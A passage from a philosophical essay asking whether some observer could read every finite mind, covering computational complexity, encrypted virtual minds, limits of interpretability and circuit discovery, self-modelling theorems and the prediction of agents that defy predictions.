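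Imaging weakens the wager, which concerned an observer who sees only replies, because a scan shows some of what happens between question and answer. But the usual scanners are far from giving full access, since they measure blood flow in blocks of brain a few millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Opening the case

With full access, an observer can settle any question about a finite machine's behaviour by exhaustive search, not only whether it will stop. For example, she can test whether two machines behave alike by running them side by side and recording each pair of states they reach. Two machines with four states each have only 16 possible pairs. If no reachable pair leads to different outputs, the machines behave alike.

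Nothing like this is possible for programs with unlimited memory. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can tell for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it adds correctly or ever answers "yes". Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as its number of lines, which anyone can count.

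For minds with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem widens the difficulty raised by the halting problem. An observer of a finite machine, by contrast, always has a general method, but it may be useless in practice because *n* bits allow 2^*n* states. An observer who had checked a billion billion states a second since the Big Bang would not yet have checked every state of a 15-byte memory, which can hold only about 15 characters of English text.

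Engineers who check hardware and software call this the state explosion problem. When they can, they avoid it by reasoning about many states at once. A house with 150 heater controllers has 300 bits and so more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, but each controller affects only its own heater. Anyone who understands one controller can understand the rest without listing the states of the whole house.

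Complexity theory describes more exactly what happens when there is no such shortcut. Suppose the observer has the circuit that computes the machine's next state. This circuit may have only a few thousand parts even if the full table would have 2^300 lines. She wants to know whether the machine can ever get from one given state to another. This problem, called reachability, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that reachability is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it, because every PSPACE problem can be efficiently translated into a question about reachability.

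The observer doesn't need much memory to work out whether the machine can reach the target state. If the machine has 300 bits and no inputs, she can run it while counting the steps in another 300 bits. If it hasn't reached the target after 2^300 steps, it never will. If the inputs vary, she can guess a halfway state, check each half of the path in the same way, and try another halfway state if that fails. She then has to remember only about 300 states at a time, which would fit in a dozen kilobytes. But both methods can take far too long. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but most computer scientists strongly doubt that one exists, because it would provide a fast way to solve every other problem in PSPACE.

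### States that need a key

A program can also hide its contents from an observer who sees every bit of its memory. Suppose a homeowner wants a computer to add two temperatures, 12 and 19, without letting anyone who inspects the computer learn them. She picks two secret numbers, 640 and 815, and adds 640 to the first temperature and 815 to the second. The computer receives 652 and 834, adds them, and returns the last three digits of the sum, 486. Her secret numbers add up to 1,455, so she subtracts its last three digits, 455, from 486 and gets 31, the sum of the two temperatures.

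An engineer watching the computer can see the numbers 652, 834 and 486 and predict every step. She may know that the computer is adding temperatures, but she can't tell what the temperatures are.

This trick works only for addition. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry published a way to both add and multiply encrypted bits, called fully homomorphic encryption, which is enough to run any circuit. It is much slower than ordinary computing, but in principle a virtual mind could run under it. If that mind judged the kitchen to be cold, an observer with full access to the computer could copy the mind's encrypted state, trace its causes and work out the next encrypted state. Without the key, she couldn't tell whether the mind judged the kitchen to be cold or warm.

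An observer with enough time could break Gentry's kind of encryption by trying every possible secret key, because the public information that lets the computer work on the encrypted bits also determines that key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A mind encrypted this way is therefore unreadable in practice, but it is readable in principle if "in principle" allows unlimited time and computing power.

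No amount of time would let an observer work out the two temperatures from their masked values alone. With suitable secret numbers, any pair of numbers from 0 to 999 could have produced 652 and 834, so the observer has to find out what the owner added. If she has thrown her secret numbers away and kept no other record, only facts about the past determine which pair is right, just as only their histories distinguish Davidson from Swampman.

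### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

Even without encryption or any other deliberate concealment, researchers can have all the data they want about a system and still fail to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard methods from brain research on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answers.

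An earlier project had photographed the chip and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting wiring diagram let researchers simulate every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and studied what the chip did while each game started up.

The first analysis applied an existing method for classifying brain cells by their connections to the chip's wiring. It sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups partly matched different jobs, such as storing or inverting a bit, but they didn't explain most of the design.

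Next they removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study patients with brain injuries. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of a few others stopped only one game. It would be wrong to call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, because each helps carry out a simple operation, such as addition, that one game needed at that point and the others did not.

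Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, though they did not directly produce it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly showed that the registers, where the chip keeps numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. For Pitfall, the test failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

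The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The clock and this signal are real parts of how the chip works, but the patterns don't explain how it adds two numbers or selects the next instruction.

Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone would not give neuroscientists a satisfying understanding of the brain. They accepted that a brain is very different from a processor, and that isolating a single function, such as one repeated arithmetic operation, might have given clearer results, so their tests don't prove that better methods would fail. They also thought that if someone could guess the right structure, testing the guess would be fairly easy. An electrical engineering student who knows what an adder is has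 a much better chance of finding one than someone who has to discover the idea from the voltages.

### Finding the part that does the work

Recent work on artificial neural networks describes this difference between finding and checking in mathematical terms. A circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of units feeds the next.

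One version of the problem is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. For example, the circuit might have to use at most 20 units and still label a certain photo "cat". Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it on the photo. But a fast method that always found one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method, and most experts think no such method exists.

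The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, since even checking a proposed circuit may then take far too long. Accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one doesn't make the search easy, and neither does using a network with few layers. An earlier study, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023), found that understanding circuits is similarly hard even after assuming away many practical obstacles.

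A more modest aim, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is achievable. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit whose removal would break it, though it may also contain many useless units. To find one, a researcher can put the units in order and imagine removing them one by one. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more unit breaks the behaviour. She can locate such a point by testing the network with half the units removed, then repeatedly testing the middle of whichever half must contain the break. For 1,000 units this takes about ten tests. Adolfi and colleagues think current methods often find circuits of roughly this kind, which would explain why the results can look convincing and still be incomplete.

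*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of how a search can go wrong. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six units. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the units are at 1, and 0 otherwise. One unit copies the second input, two copy the first, two are at 1 when the inputs differ, and one is always at 0, so the network's output always equals the second input.

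The unit that copies the second input can do this on its own. But if a search that removes one unit at a time has narrowed the network down to that unit and the two that copy the first input, it will stop there, because removing any one of the three spoils the output. Removing both copies of the first input together would be harmless. One copy of the first input and a unit that is at 1 when the inputs differ can also do the job together, though neither can do it alone. Two circuits with no unit in common can therefore produce the same behaviour, and someone who finds one of them may wrongly conclude that it is the only explanation.

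Hadad and colleagues also compared two ways of finding circuits in small image-recognition networks. One method checks a circuit on sample images, while the other proves that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every slightly altered version of an image. On a standard set of small photos, the sampling method took about a quarter of a second per circuit, but only 46.5% of its circuits stayed close to the network under all such alterations. The proof method took about 50 minutes per circuit, and all of its circuits stayed close. They were only slightly larger on average. Such proofs are not yet feasible for the largest models.

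The hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have some structure that makes them easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fast method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest faithful circuit. Most circuit methods also explain how a model produces one token (a word or piece of a word), as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, while a plan may extend over thousands of tokens.

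### How capable is capable enough

If "sufficiently capable" allows for any finite amount of time, the cost of computation is no objection to the thesis. With full access, an observer can eventually answer every question about how a finite machine behaves, and she can break any encryption whose key she could recognise by trial. She may have to outlast the stars, but the thesis sets no deadline. (How much memory she needs to represent the whole machine is a separate question.)

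The thesis is that for every finite mind there is some observer who could read it, which doesn't require one observer who could read them all. If encryption is as secure as cryptographers believe, no observer with a fixed speed and a fixed deadline could read every finite mind. Someone could take a virtual mind that the observer reads easily and run it in encrypted form, with a key too long for the observer to break in time. The mind would have the same thoughts, and the person with the key could still read them on an ordinary computer.

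The observer therefore needs more than speed. She needs the right ideas about what to look for, as the student with the microprocessor does, and sometimes a fact she cannot learn by inspecting the machine. If she has only black-box access, she also needs to know an upper limit on the number of states, and she needs either a way to restart the machine or some luck with the order in which she presses its buttons.

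A mind that grew up without anyone trying to hide its thoughts may be far easier to read than these hard cases. Its parts probably do recognisable jobs, and many of its states probably work alike, as in the house with 150 controllers. But an observer has to study a mind to find out whether it is like this. Being finite doesn't guarantee it, since the encrypted mind is finite too.

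## Whether a system can hold a complete model of its equal or of itself

However long an observer works, it needs memory to store what it finds. A complete model of a system represents each of the system's states differently. The heater controller has four states, so a complete model of it needs at least four. A two-bit observer has exactly four states, so it can hold the model, but it then has no memory left for keeping time, running a heater or working out what the controller will do next.

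### Two systems of the same size

Suppose A and B are two-bit devices. Each has four states, which makes 16 possible pairs. If A always holds a complete model of B's present state, then A's state determines B's, so at most four of the 16 pairs can ever occur. If B also holds a complete model of A, neither device can change unless the other changes at the same moment.

Two equals can still model each other completely if each keeps enough space for the other. For example, a wire with no delay could connect a gauge in the kitchen to one in the cellar. Each gauge has one bit for its own room and one for the other room.

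| Kitchen | Cellar | Kitchen gauge (own room, other room) | Cellar gauge (own room, other room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | cold | cold, cold | cold, cold |
| cold | warm | cold, warm | warm, cold |
| warm | cold | warm, cold | cold, warm |
| warm | warm | warm, warm | warm, warm |

Only four pairs of gauge states occur, yet the two temperatures vary freely. Each gauge uses half its memory to represent the other. Every system needs enough memory for everything that varies independently in any of them, so in a house with ten rooms, each gauge would need ten bits, nine of them for the other rooms.

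A delay makes more pairs possible but doesn't save memory. If A and B each copy the other's last state at every tick, all 16 pairs can occur. But the devices then swap their contents forever, so neither can respond to a sensor. Each device's record is also one tick out of date.

### Ways of saving memory

The count assumes the modelled system uses all its possible states. A system of 100 bits has about 10^30 of them, but if it only visits 1,000, the observer can number those and record the current one in 10 bits. She must also know which state each number stands for. A full list would take 100,000 bits, so she saves memory only if a short rule can replace the list. For example, if exactly one lamp in a row of 100 is lit at any time, she can number the states by the lit lamp's position and record the current one in seven bits.

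Compression helps less when two equals model each other. If one starts using spare memory to model the other, it visits more states than before and becomes harder to model.

The observer can also write things down, as Turing's clerk did. But an observer with a notebook is a larger system, and the counting argument still applies to that system.

An observer can also examine the other system piece by piece. If a 300-bit machine is paused, she can count its 1s using two nine-bit counters, one for her place and one for the running total. She never holds the whole state, but she can reread any bit. If the machine keeps running, though, the first bits may have changed before she reaches the last.

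The most useful way to make a model smaller is to leave things out. A model of the controller that ignores the heater bit needs only two states and, though incomplete, still shows whether the controller takes the room to be cold. Similarly, one of McCarthy's Life robots might work out that another of the same build is looking for a way round a wall, without recording most of the other's memory. Equals can therefore read a good deal of each other's minds without a complete model. The count limits which observers could hold everything at once, but it is consistent with the claim that some larger observer could read every state.

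### Hayek on brains that explain brains

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), argued for a stricter limit. He regarded the brain as an apparatus for classifying things, and thought that explaining something meant building a model of it in the brain from parts whose behaviour was already familiar. He claimed that any such apparatus must be more complex than the things it classifies. If so, a human brain can't fully explain itself or another brain of equal complexity.

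Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of headings under which a classifying apparatus sorts it, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of classes to which it must respond differently. With ten yes-or-no headings, the object's complexity is ten, but the apparatus has to distinguish 1,024 combinations. In Hayek's example of a machine that sorts objects by length, each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many.

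He also described a calculating machine whose highest result is 999,999,999. It can't count the different calculations it can do, because 500 million pairs of numbers add up to that total, and nearly as many add up to the total just below it.

This argument is flawed because it measures the object and the apparatus differently. An object with ten yes-or-no properties has 1,024 possible states, and so does an apparatus with ten bits, so the apparatus can respond differently to every state of the object without being any larger. Counting therefore shows only that the apparatus needs at least as many states as the object. It needs more if it has to do anything besides hold the record, as it must to explain something. Hayek's conclusion is therefore roughly right about a brain that tries to hold every detail of its equal at once and also think about it, though the extra room is needed for thinking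 rather than classifying.

Hayek also argued that a model must show how each part would behave in other situations as well as the present one, so the brain that builds it must be able to represent far more behavior than the object ever shows. But a short rule can cover many situations. "Set the heater by the stored reading, then store the new one" covers all eight lines of the controller's table, and a house with 150 controllers equally well.

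Hayek's distinction between explaining a principle and explaining the detail is more persuasive. Someone may understand how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed without being able to say where the hands of a particular clock will be. We may know exactly how waves form on water and still never be able to predict the shape of the next wave at a given place. Hayek thought we could explain the principle on which brains work, and he considered his own theory a sketch of such an explanation. He denied only that a human brain could follow its own working in full detail.

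Hayek also allowed that people who knew the principle might build a machine that reproduced a brain's action and predicted what it would do, and that a more complex brain might do the same. This gives a defender of the thesis nearly everything they want from him, since such a machine could be the larger observer, although it would still have to interpret what it predicted.

The philosopher Edward Feser is sympathetic to Hayek but finds his main statement of the argument not entirely clear. In *Hayek's Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, Feser connects the argument with rules that people follow without being able to state them. For example, English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could give the rule. A linguist can state it, but while she does so she relies on other rules that she hasn't put into words. Feser quotes a later essay in which Hayek denied that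 any particular rule must stay hidden but claimed that some always will. On this reading, nobody can state all of their own rules at once, but a colleague could write down the ones the linguist was relying on.

### A map of England in England

A system that models itself seems to face an extra difficulty, because the model must also represent itself. The philosopher Josiah Royce gave the classic illustration in *The World and the Individual* (1899). Suppose someone levels a piece of ground in England and draws a perfect map of England on it. The map must show everything in the country, including itself, so it must contain a smaller map, which contains a smaller one still, and so on without end.

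Royce didn't think this was absurd, and he used the map to argue that a single clear plan can determine an infinite series. But no real surface could hold the series. At a scale of one to a million, a map of England is about 60 centimetres tall. The map on that map is less than a thousandth of a millimetre tall, and the next would be far smaller than an atom. A map made of a finite number of dots has to end the series at some point, so it leaves out some of its own detail.

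Herbert Feigl's autocerebroscope raises a similar difficulty for brains. In "The 'Mental' and the 'Physical'" (1958), Feigl imagined an instrument that would let a person watch her own brain activity during an experience. She might listen to a chord and see on a screen what her brain was doing as she heard it. Feigl hoped that this would let people match their own experiences with events in their brains.

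Hearing the chord causes no special trouble, but a loop forms if she turns the instrument on the part of her brain with which she sees the screen. What she sees changes the activity in that part, which changes the picture, which changes what she sees. A video camera pointed at its own monitor produces the same effect, a row of screens within screens, each a little later than the one around it. The delay prevents a contradiction, but it also means that she always sees her brain as it was slightly earlier. She also couldn't take in the whole picture, because the part of her brain that registers the screen would need a different state for every state of the whole brain.

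### What a part can tell about the whole

The physicist and philosopher Thomas Breuer turned this last point into a theorem. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), he proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system develops.

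The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the observer's record depends only on his own present state. The second is that he is only a part of the system, in the sense that the whole system can be in different states while he is in the same one. His record is then the same in all of those states, so he can't tell them apart.

A system of three bits is enough to show this. The first two bits are the observer, and the third is everything else.

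| Observer's bits | Possible states of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 |
| 01 | 010 or 011 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 |
| 11 | 110 or 111 |

The observer might try to do better by copying the third bit into its second bit. The system can then be only in 000, 011, 100 or 111, and the observer's bits are different in each, so it has an exact record of the whole system, itself included. But it has lost whatever its second bit held before, and if a fault then flips the third bit, the record becomes wrong without any change in the observer. So an observer inside a system can distinguish some of the system's states from one another, but not all of them.

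An outside observer with three bits of her own could distinguish all eight states. Breuer's theorem applies to observers inside the system they measure, so it does not contradict the thesis as long as a larger observer can stand outside the mind she is reading.

The theorem does not apply to a system that observes itself as a whole, with no part left over, because the second assumption then fails. By the definition, the three bits together are a complete model of themselves, since any difference in the system is also a difference in the model. But a stone is a complete model of itself in the same sense, and nobody would say that it reads itself. A system that used its entire state as its self-model would be in that state, but it would have nothing further that identified the state or recorded what it was about.

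In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, the physicist Sven Aerts reached a related result without comparing sizes. He treated an observation as an interaction that leaves the observer in a state showing "yes" or "no". An observation is perfect if its answer would be right for every state of the observed system. He also required that any observer who can test for a definite property be able to test for its absence by swapping the two answers.

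A system that observes itself can face a question it cannot answer correctly. Suppose a device lights a lamp for "yes", leaves it dark for "no", and has to report on its own present answer. If asked whether its answer is "yes", either answer is true. If asked whether its answer is "no", both answers are false. If the lamp is lit, the device's answer is "yes", so the lamp should be dark. If the lamp is dark, its answer is "no", so the lamp should be lit.

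Aerts applied a similar argument to an observer's reliability. He showed that an observer who can perfectly observe some definite fact about himself can't also perfectly observe that he has this ability. Since Aerts counted this ability as part of an observer's state, he concluded that no observer can perfectly observe his own state. A second observer could check the first, but would face the same limit when observing herself.

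This notion of observation is very demanding. An observer's preparation to look is part of the state he is observing, so a perfect self-observer would have to be right however he had prepared himself. Aerts accepted that real observers can observe many properties with a high probability of success. His theorem also concerns only the present state, and the lamp can correctly show what its answer was a moment ago.

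### Programs that contain their own text

Royce's map needs a smaller map inside it because a map is a picture. A set of instructions for making something can include itself without any such regress. Here is an example:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks, and count the words you have written: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks, and count the words you have written:"

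Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole of it again and then counts its 34 words. Yet no part of the instruction contains a copy of the whole. The quoted part has only 17 words, which the reader writes out twice, once as they stand and once in quotation marks.

Programmers can use the same method to write programs that print their own text. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which says that whatever a program can compute from the text of a program, some program can compute from its own text. Such a program might count its own words, translate itself into another programming language, or work out its own first thousand steps.

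The proof builds the program in a few steps:

1. For any program *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the program that runs *x* with the text of *x* as its first input. If *d*(*x*) also receives an input *y*, it passes *y* on to *x* as the second input.
2. Choose the task, which is to compute some function *g* from a program's text and an input *y*.
3. Write a program *p* that takes *x* and *y*, works out the text of *d*(*x*), and computes *g*(*d*(*x*), *y*).
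4. Let *e* be *d*(*p*). Running *e* on *y* means running *p* on *p* and *y*, which gives *g*(*d*(*p*), *y*). But *d*(*p*) is *e*, so the result is *g*(*e*, *y*).

The program *e* has therefore done the chosen task with its own text. In the word-counting example, the quoted words correspond to *p*, putting them in front of a quoted copy of themselves corresponds to *d*, and counting is the task.

In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, the physicist Karl Svozil (2016) takes the theorem to show that a system able to run any program can contain a complete description of itself. He cautions that the theorem doesn't give the system a way to discover this description by experiment, and that having the description doesn't let the system foresee everything it will do.

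### The text of a program and its running state

A program's text normally stays the same while the program runs, but its state changes at every step. The text is in effect a transition table, so a virtual mind that has its own text could work out what it would do if it received a cold temperature reading in any given state. But the text doesn't show whether the mind currently believes that the kitchen is cold, because that depends on what is in its memory.

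The mind could also inspect its memory. Reading a bit on a digital computer needn't change that bit, but the mind has to store the result somewhere, and storing it in the same memory changes that memory. A full copy would also have to include the space that holds the copy. Programmers who want a complete record of a computer's memory after a crash can have the computer write the record to a disk, where it won't overwrite the memory they want to see.

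Svozil treats this as a general limit on self-inspection. If measuring a property always changes it, a system can't correctly measure all of its own properties. He grants that in classical physics the disturbance could in principle be as small as one liked, for example if a very light pendulum were used to measure a very heavy one. In quantum physics an interaction can't be smaller than a certain amount, so the disturbance never disappears.

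A page containing only the 34-word instruction yields a complete description of itself. The three-bit system also had an exact record of itself after the observer copied the third bit. But no part of a system with fixed memory can record the whole correctly for every state the rest could be in.

### Computers that simulate themselves

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) used the recursion theorem to prove that a computer could simulate the entire universe it belongs to, including itself. The proof assumes that the universe consists of a computer and its surroundings, that it develops step by step and deterministically under rules a computer can follow, and that the computer in it can run any program. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions.

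Suppose someone wants to know the state of such a universe 1,000 steps after the start. Wolpert proved that there is a program to compute it. Whatever state the surroundings start in, the computer running that program will eventually stop with a complete description of the universe at step 1,000, including the computer's own state at that step. A different step generally needs a different program, but there is a method for constructing each one.

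In Wolpert's example, the computer is a laptop. Its owner loads the program and enters the present state of everything outside the laptop, including herself. She then isolates the laptop and runs the program.

According to Wolpert, a laptop can simulate itself without an endless regress of laptops simulating laptops, like the regress in Royce's map, because the result arrives later than the moment it describes. Suppose the calculation takes a million steps and describes the laptop at step 1,000. At that point the laptop had done only a thousandth of the work, so it has to reproduce only that early stage of its calculation, not the finished answer. When it stops, it has an exact account of an earlier state of itself.

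Wolpert compares the supposed regress with an old argument that no machine could make a copy of itself without destroying itself. The mathematician John von Neumann refuted that argument by designing a machine that could. The machine carries a description of itself, which it first follows as instructions for building the new machine and then copies into that machine. Wolpert considers von Neumann's proof essentially identical to Kleene's.

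The self-simulating laptop doesn't escape the counting argument, because its memory isn't fixed. Wolpert assumes that someone can extend it by any finite amount, any number of times. A laptop with fixed memory would have to fit a description of that entire memory, and of the surroundings too, into the memory itself. It might succeed for an early moment, when most of the memory was still blank and easy to describe, but it couldn't do so for every state. Kleene's theorem in its general form also assumes unlimited memory. A self-printing program, by contrast, needs very little, and a small finite machine can run one. Breuer's theorem needs no assumption about unlimited memory, as his limit already appears with three bits. (Wolpert's theorems about what he calls inference devices are limits on prediction.)

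### What a self-model leaves out

Most systems that track themselves use a model that is far from complete. A phone that displays "43%" models its battery as a single number, which is useful because it leaves out nearly everything about the chemistry.

In *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), McDermott argued that a mind's model of itself must leave out certain things, including the cause of its own decisions. In his example, a robot is near a bomb with a burning fuse and can use its model of the world to predict that the bomb will explode. If the robot treated itself as just another mechanism in the room, it might predict that it will roll away, since robots of its design do that. It might then conclude that it is safe and stay where it is. To choose well, it has to treat its next move as open and compare what would happen if it stayed with what would happen if it left. McDermott held that a system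 has free will if it makes decisions using a model in which it treats itself as exempt from causes.

A self-model also leaves out most of how perception works. A robot that sees a straight stick half in water needs to know that the stick looks bent but isn't, so it must model itself as something that perceives and can be mistaken. The model doesn't need to describe how the robot's program finds edges in the camera image. Similarly, the robot may compare the light at many points before it classifies a surface as red, but its self-model may contain only the result. If asked what makes red things look different from green ones, the robot can answer only that they look red. McDermott thought that having an experience of red amounts to having a self-model like this, which many philosophers would dispute.

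Whether or not he was right about experience, the robot can't learn from its self-model the reasons that the model leaves out. An engineer with full access could trace the comparisons that led the robot to classify the surface as red and the calculations that made it roll away from the bomb. She would also find the self-model, which represents the redness as simple and the decision as uncaused, and which she would need to read to explain the robot's answers to questions about itself.

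## Predicting a system that reacts to the prediction

McDermott's robot had to treat its own next move as open. A forecaster has a different problem when the system she is studying learns her prediction and responds to it.

The simplest example is a lamp with two buttons, "on" and "off". Each minute the forecaster presses a button to say what the lamp will do in the next minute, and the lamp does the opposite. Its transition table needs only two lines, because its next state depends only on which button was pressed.

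| Button pressed | Lamp in the next minute |
|---|---|
| on | off |
| off | on |

The forecaster knows everything about this lamp, but any prediction she announces by pressing a button will be false. She can still predict the lamp correctly in private. If she decides to press "on" and writes "off" in her notebook, the written prediction will be correct.

The system would be harder to predict if it could find out what was in the notebook. Philosophers have argued about whether it could do that simply by reasoning as the forecaster does.

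### Copying the predictor's reasoning

In "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine couldn't answer every question about its own future, even in a world that obeyed Newton's laws exactly. One reason he gave was that giving the machine information about its own state changes that state. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father helped fulfill a prophecy by trying to prevent it. Takács reports that Popper also drew on Gödel's work in logic.

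Popper's machine is part of the world it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers use "embedded predictability" for what a being or machine inside the universe could predict, as opposed to what an outside observer could. An outside observer's predictions don't affect the universe, so they can't make themselves false.

Donald MacKay, who worked on the brain and on information theory, made an argument about belief rather than calculation. In "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960), he supposed that a scientist had a complete and correct description of someone's brain. If the description implies that a woman in a restaurant will order soup, and she comes to believe this, her brain changes and the description is out of date. The scientist might find another prediction that accounts for this change and would be true if she believed it. But if she didn't believe it, it would describe her brain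 incorrectly, so she would not be mistaken. MacKay concluded that she is not unconditionally bound to believe any complete prediction of her choice, even if her brain is entirely mechanical.

The scientist could still make a correct prediction and keep it from her. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) tried to rule out even a correct secret prediction. He imagined a chooser who wants above all to do something the predictor hasn't predicted. For example, tea might be worth 7 points to a man and coffee 5, with 3 more points if his order surprises the predictor. If the predictor expects tea, he gets 8 points for coffee and only 7 for tea, so he orders coffee. If surprise were worth only 1 point, he would order tea whatever the prediction. Scriven called someone contrapredictive if surprise is worth more to him than the biggest difference in value between his options.

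Such a man could decide by tossing a coin, which would make him as hard to predict as the coin. Scriven thought the man could often do better by copying the predictor's reasoning. Suppose he knows all the information she is using and has time to work out what it implies about his order. If it implies tea, he will order coffee, so some of the information must be false. True information therefore can't imply any particular order. Scriven concluded that the predictor couldn't rationally reach a prediction, even one she kept secret.

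She can't get around this by reversing her prediction, because the man copies all of her reasoning, including the reversal, and defies her final conclusion. He can also defy several predictors at once, but with *n* options he can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions. If tea and coffee are the only options, and one predictor says tea and another says coffee, one of them will be right.

Scriven expected the objection that nobody could defy a prediction based on complete knowledge of that person. He replied with an experiment. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. The guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. If they repeat this ten times, there is one chance in 1,024 that none of the guesses match.

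This shows that Scriven could defy predictions he heard, as the lamp can. To defy a prediction that nobody has told him, he has to finish reproducing it himself before he chooses, and he assumed that he could.

### Who finishes first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson questioned Scriven's assumption that the predictor and the avoider, the man trying to escape prediction, can both have enough time to finish calculating. The predictor must have time to finish her calculation, since otherwise her failure shows only that she needed a faster computer. The avoider must have time to finish copying it. But how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does, so there may be no pair of times that lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that such a pair exists the Compatibility Premise and found no reason to believe it.

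A simple case shows how it could fail. Suppose each can find out what the other will do only by simulating the other's calculation, which takes as long as the calculation itself. The avoider has three hours, and if he hasn't finished by then, he turns left out of habit.

| Predictor's time | Avoider's time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3 hours | the predictor sees that he will run out of time and turn left |
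| 3 hours | 10 hours | the predictor runs out of time and has to guess |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | neither finishes in time to use the result |

With ten hours, the predictor can simulate all three hours of the avoider's work. The avoider can simulate only the first three hours of hers, so he doesn't learn her prediction and can't defy it. With more time he might be able to, but a predictor with still more time would predict him correctly.

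Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any predictor there is some avoider she can't predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that a single avoider would escape every possible predictor. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that every number has a larger one doesn't imply that there is a largest number.

Scriven could suppose instead that the avoider delays his choice until he has finished calculating, however long that takes. Lewis and Richardson replied that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could finish later, so both would finish and the Compatibility Premise would be true. The premise could be false only if both calculated forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied was possible even in principle.

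I think this reply succeeds against Scriven, and it fits the thesis that for any finite mind, some sufficiently capable observer could read it. But it doesn't solve the lamp case, because the forecaster does all the calculating and supplies the result, so the lamp never runs out of time.

### Devices that answer yes or no

Wolpert, whose self-simulating laptop appeared earlier, proved limits that don't depend on either side running out of time. According to his *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, they apply even to an infinitely fast computer. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he restates them in terms of what he calls inference devices. His definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, since all three involve correctly answering questions about the world.

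We can picture an inference device as a box with a dial and a lamp. Someone sets the dial to choose a question, and the lamp lights up for yes or stays dark for no. Wolpert describes such a device with two functions, each of which takes a complete history of the world, past and future, and gives one fact about the device in that history.

- The setup function, *X*, gives the position of the dial. More generally, it includes the question, any program the device runs and any information someone has fed into it.
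- The conclusion function, *Y*, gives the answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one possible history.

A device weakly infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question of whether it has that value. "Guarantees" means that the answer is correct in every possible history with that setup. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories. Here it is with a room's temperature as the quantity:

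| History | Dial | Answer | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | cold |
| *b* | 2 | no | cold |
| *c* | 1 | no | warm |

At setting 1, the device correctly answers "Is the room cold?" in both *a* and *c*. Setting 2 occurs only in *b*, where "no" is the correct answer to "Is the room warm?" The device therefore weakly infers the temperature.

At setting 2 the device always answers no, and it is right only because the room happens to be cold whenever the dial is at 2. Wolpert deliberately made weak inference this easy to achieve. If a device can't do it, the device can't do anything harder, such as answering correctly because it understands the question.

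No device can weakly infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup that guaranteed a correct reply to "Is your answer no?", the question Aerts's lamp could not answer correctly. In symbols, *Y* would have to equal −*Y*, which is impossible when *Y* is 1 or −1.

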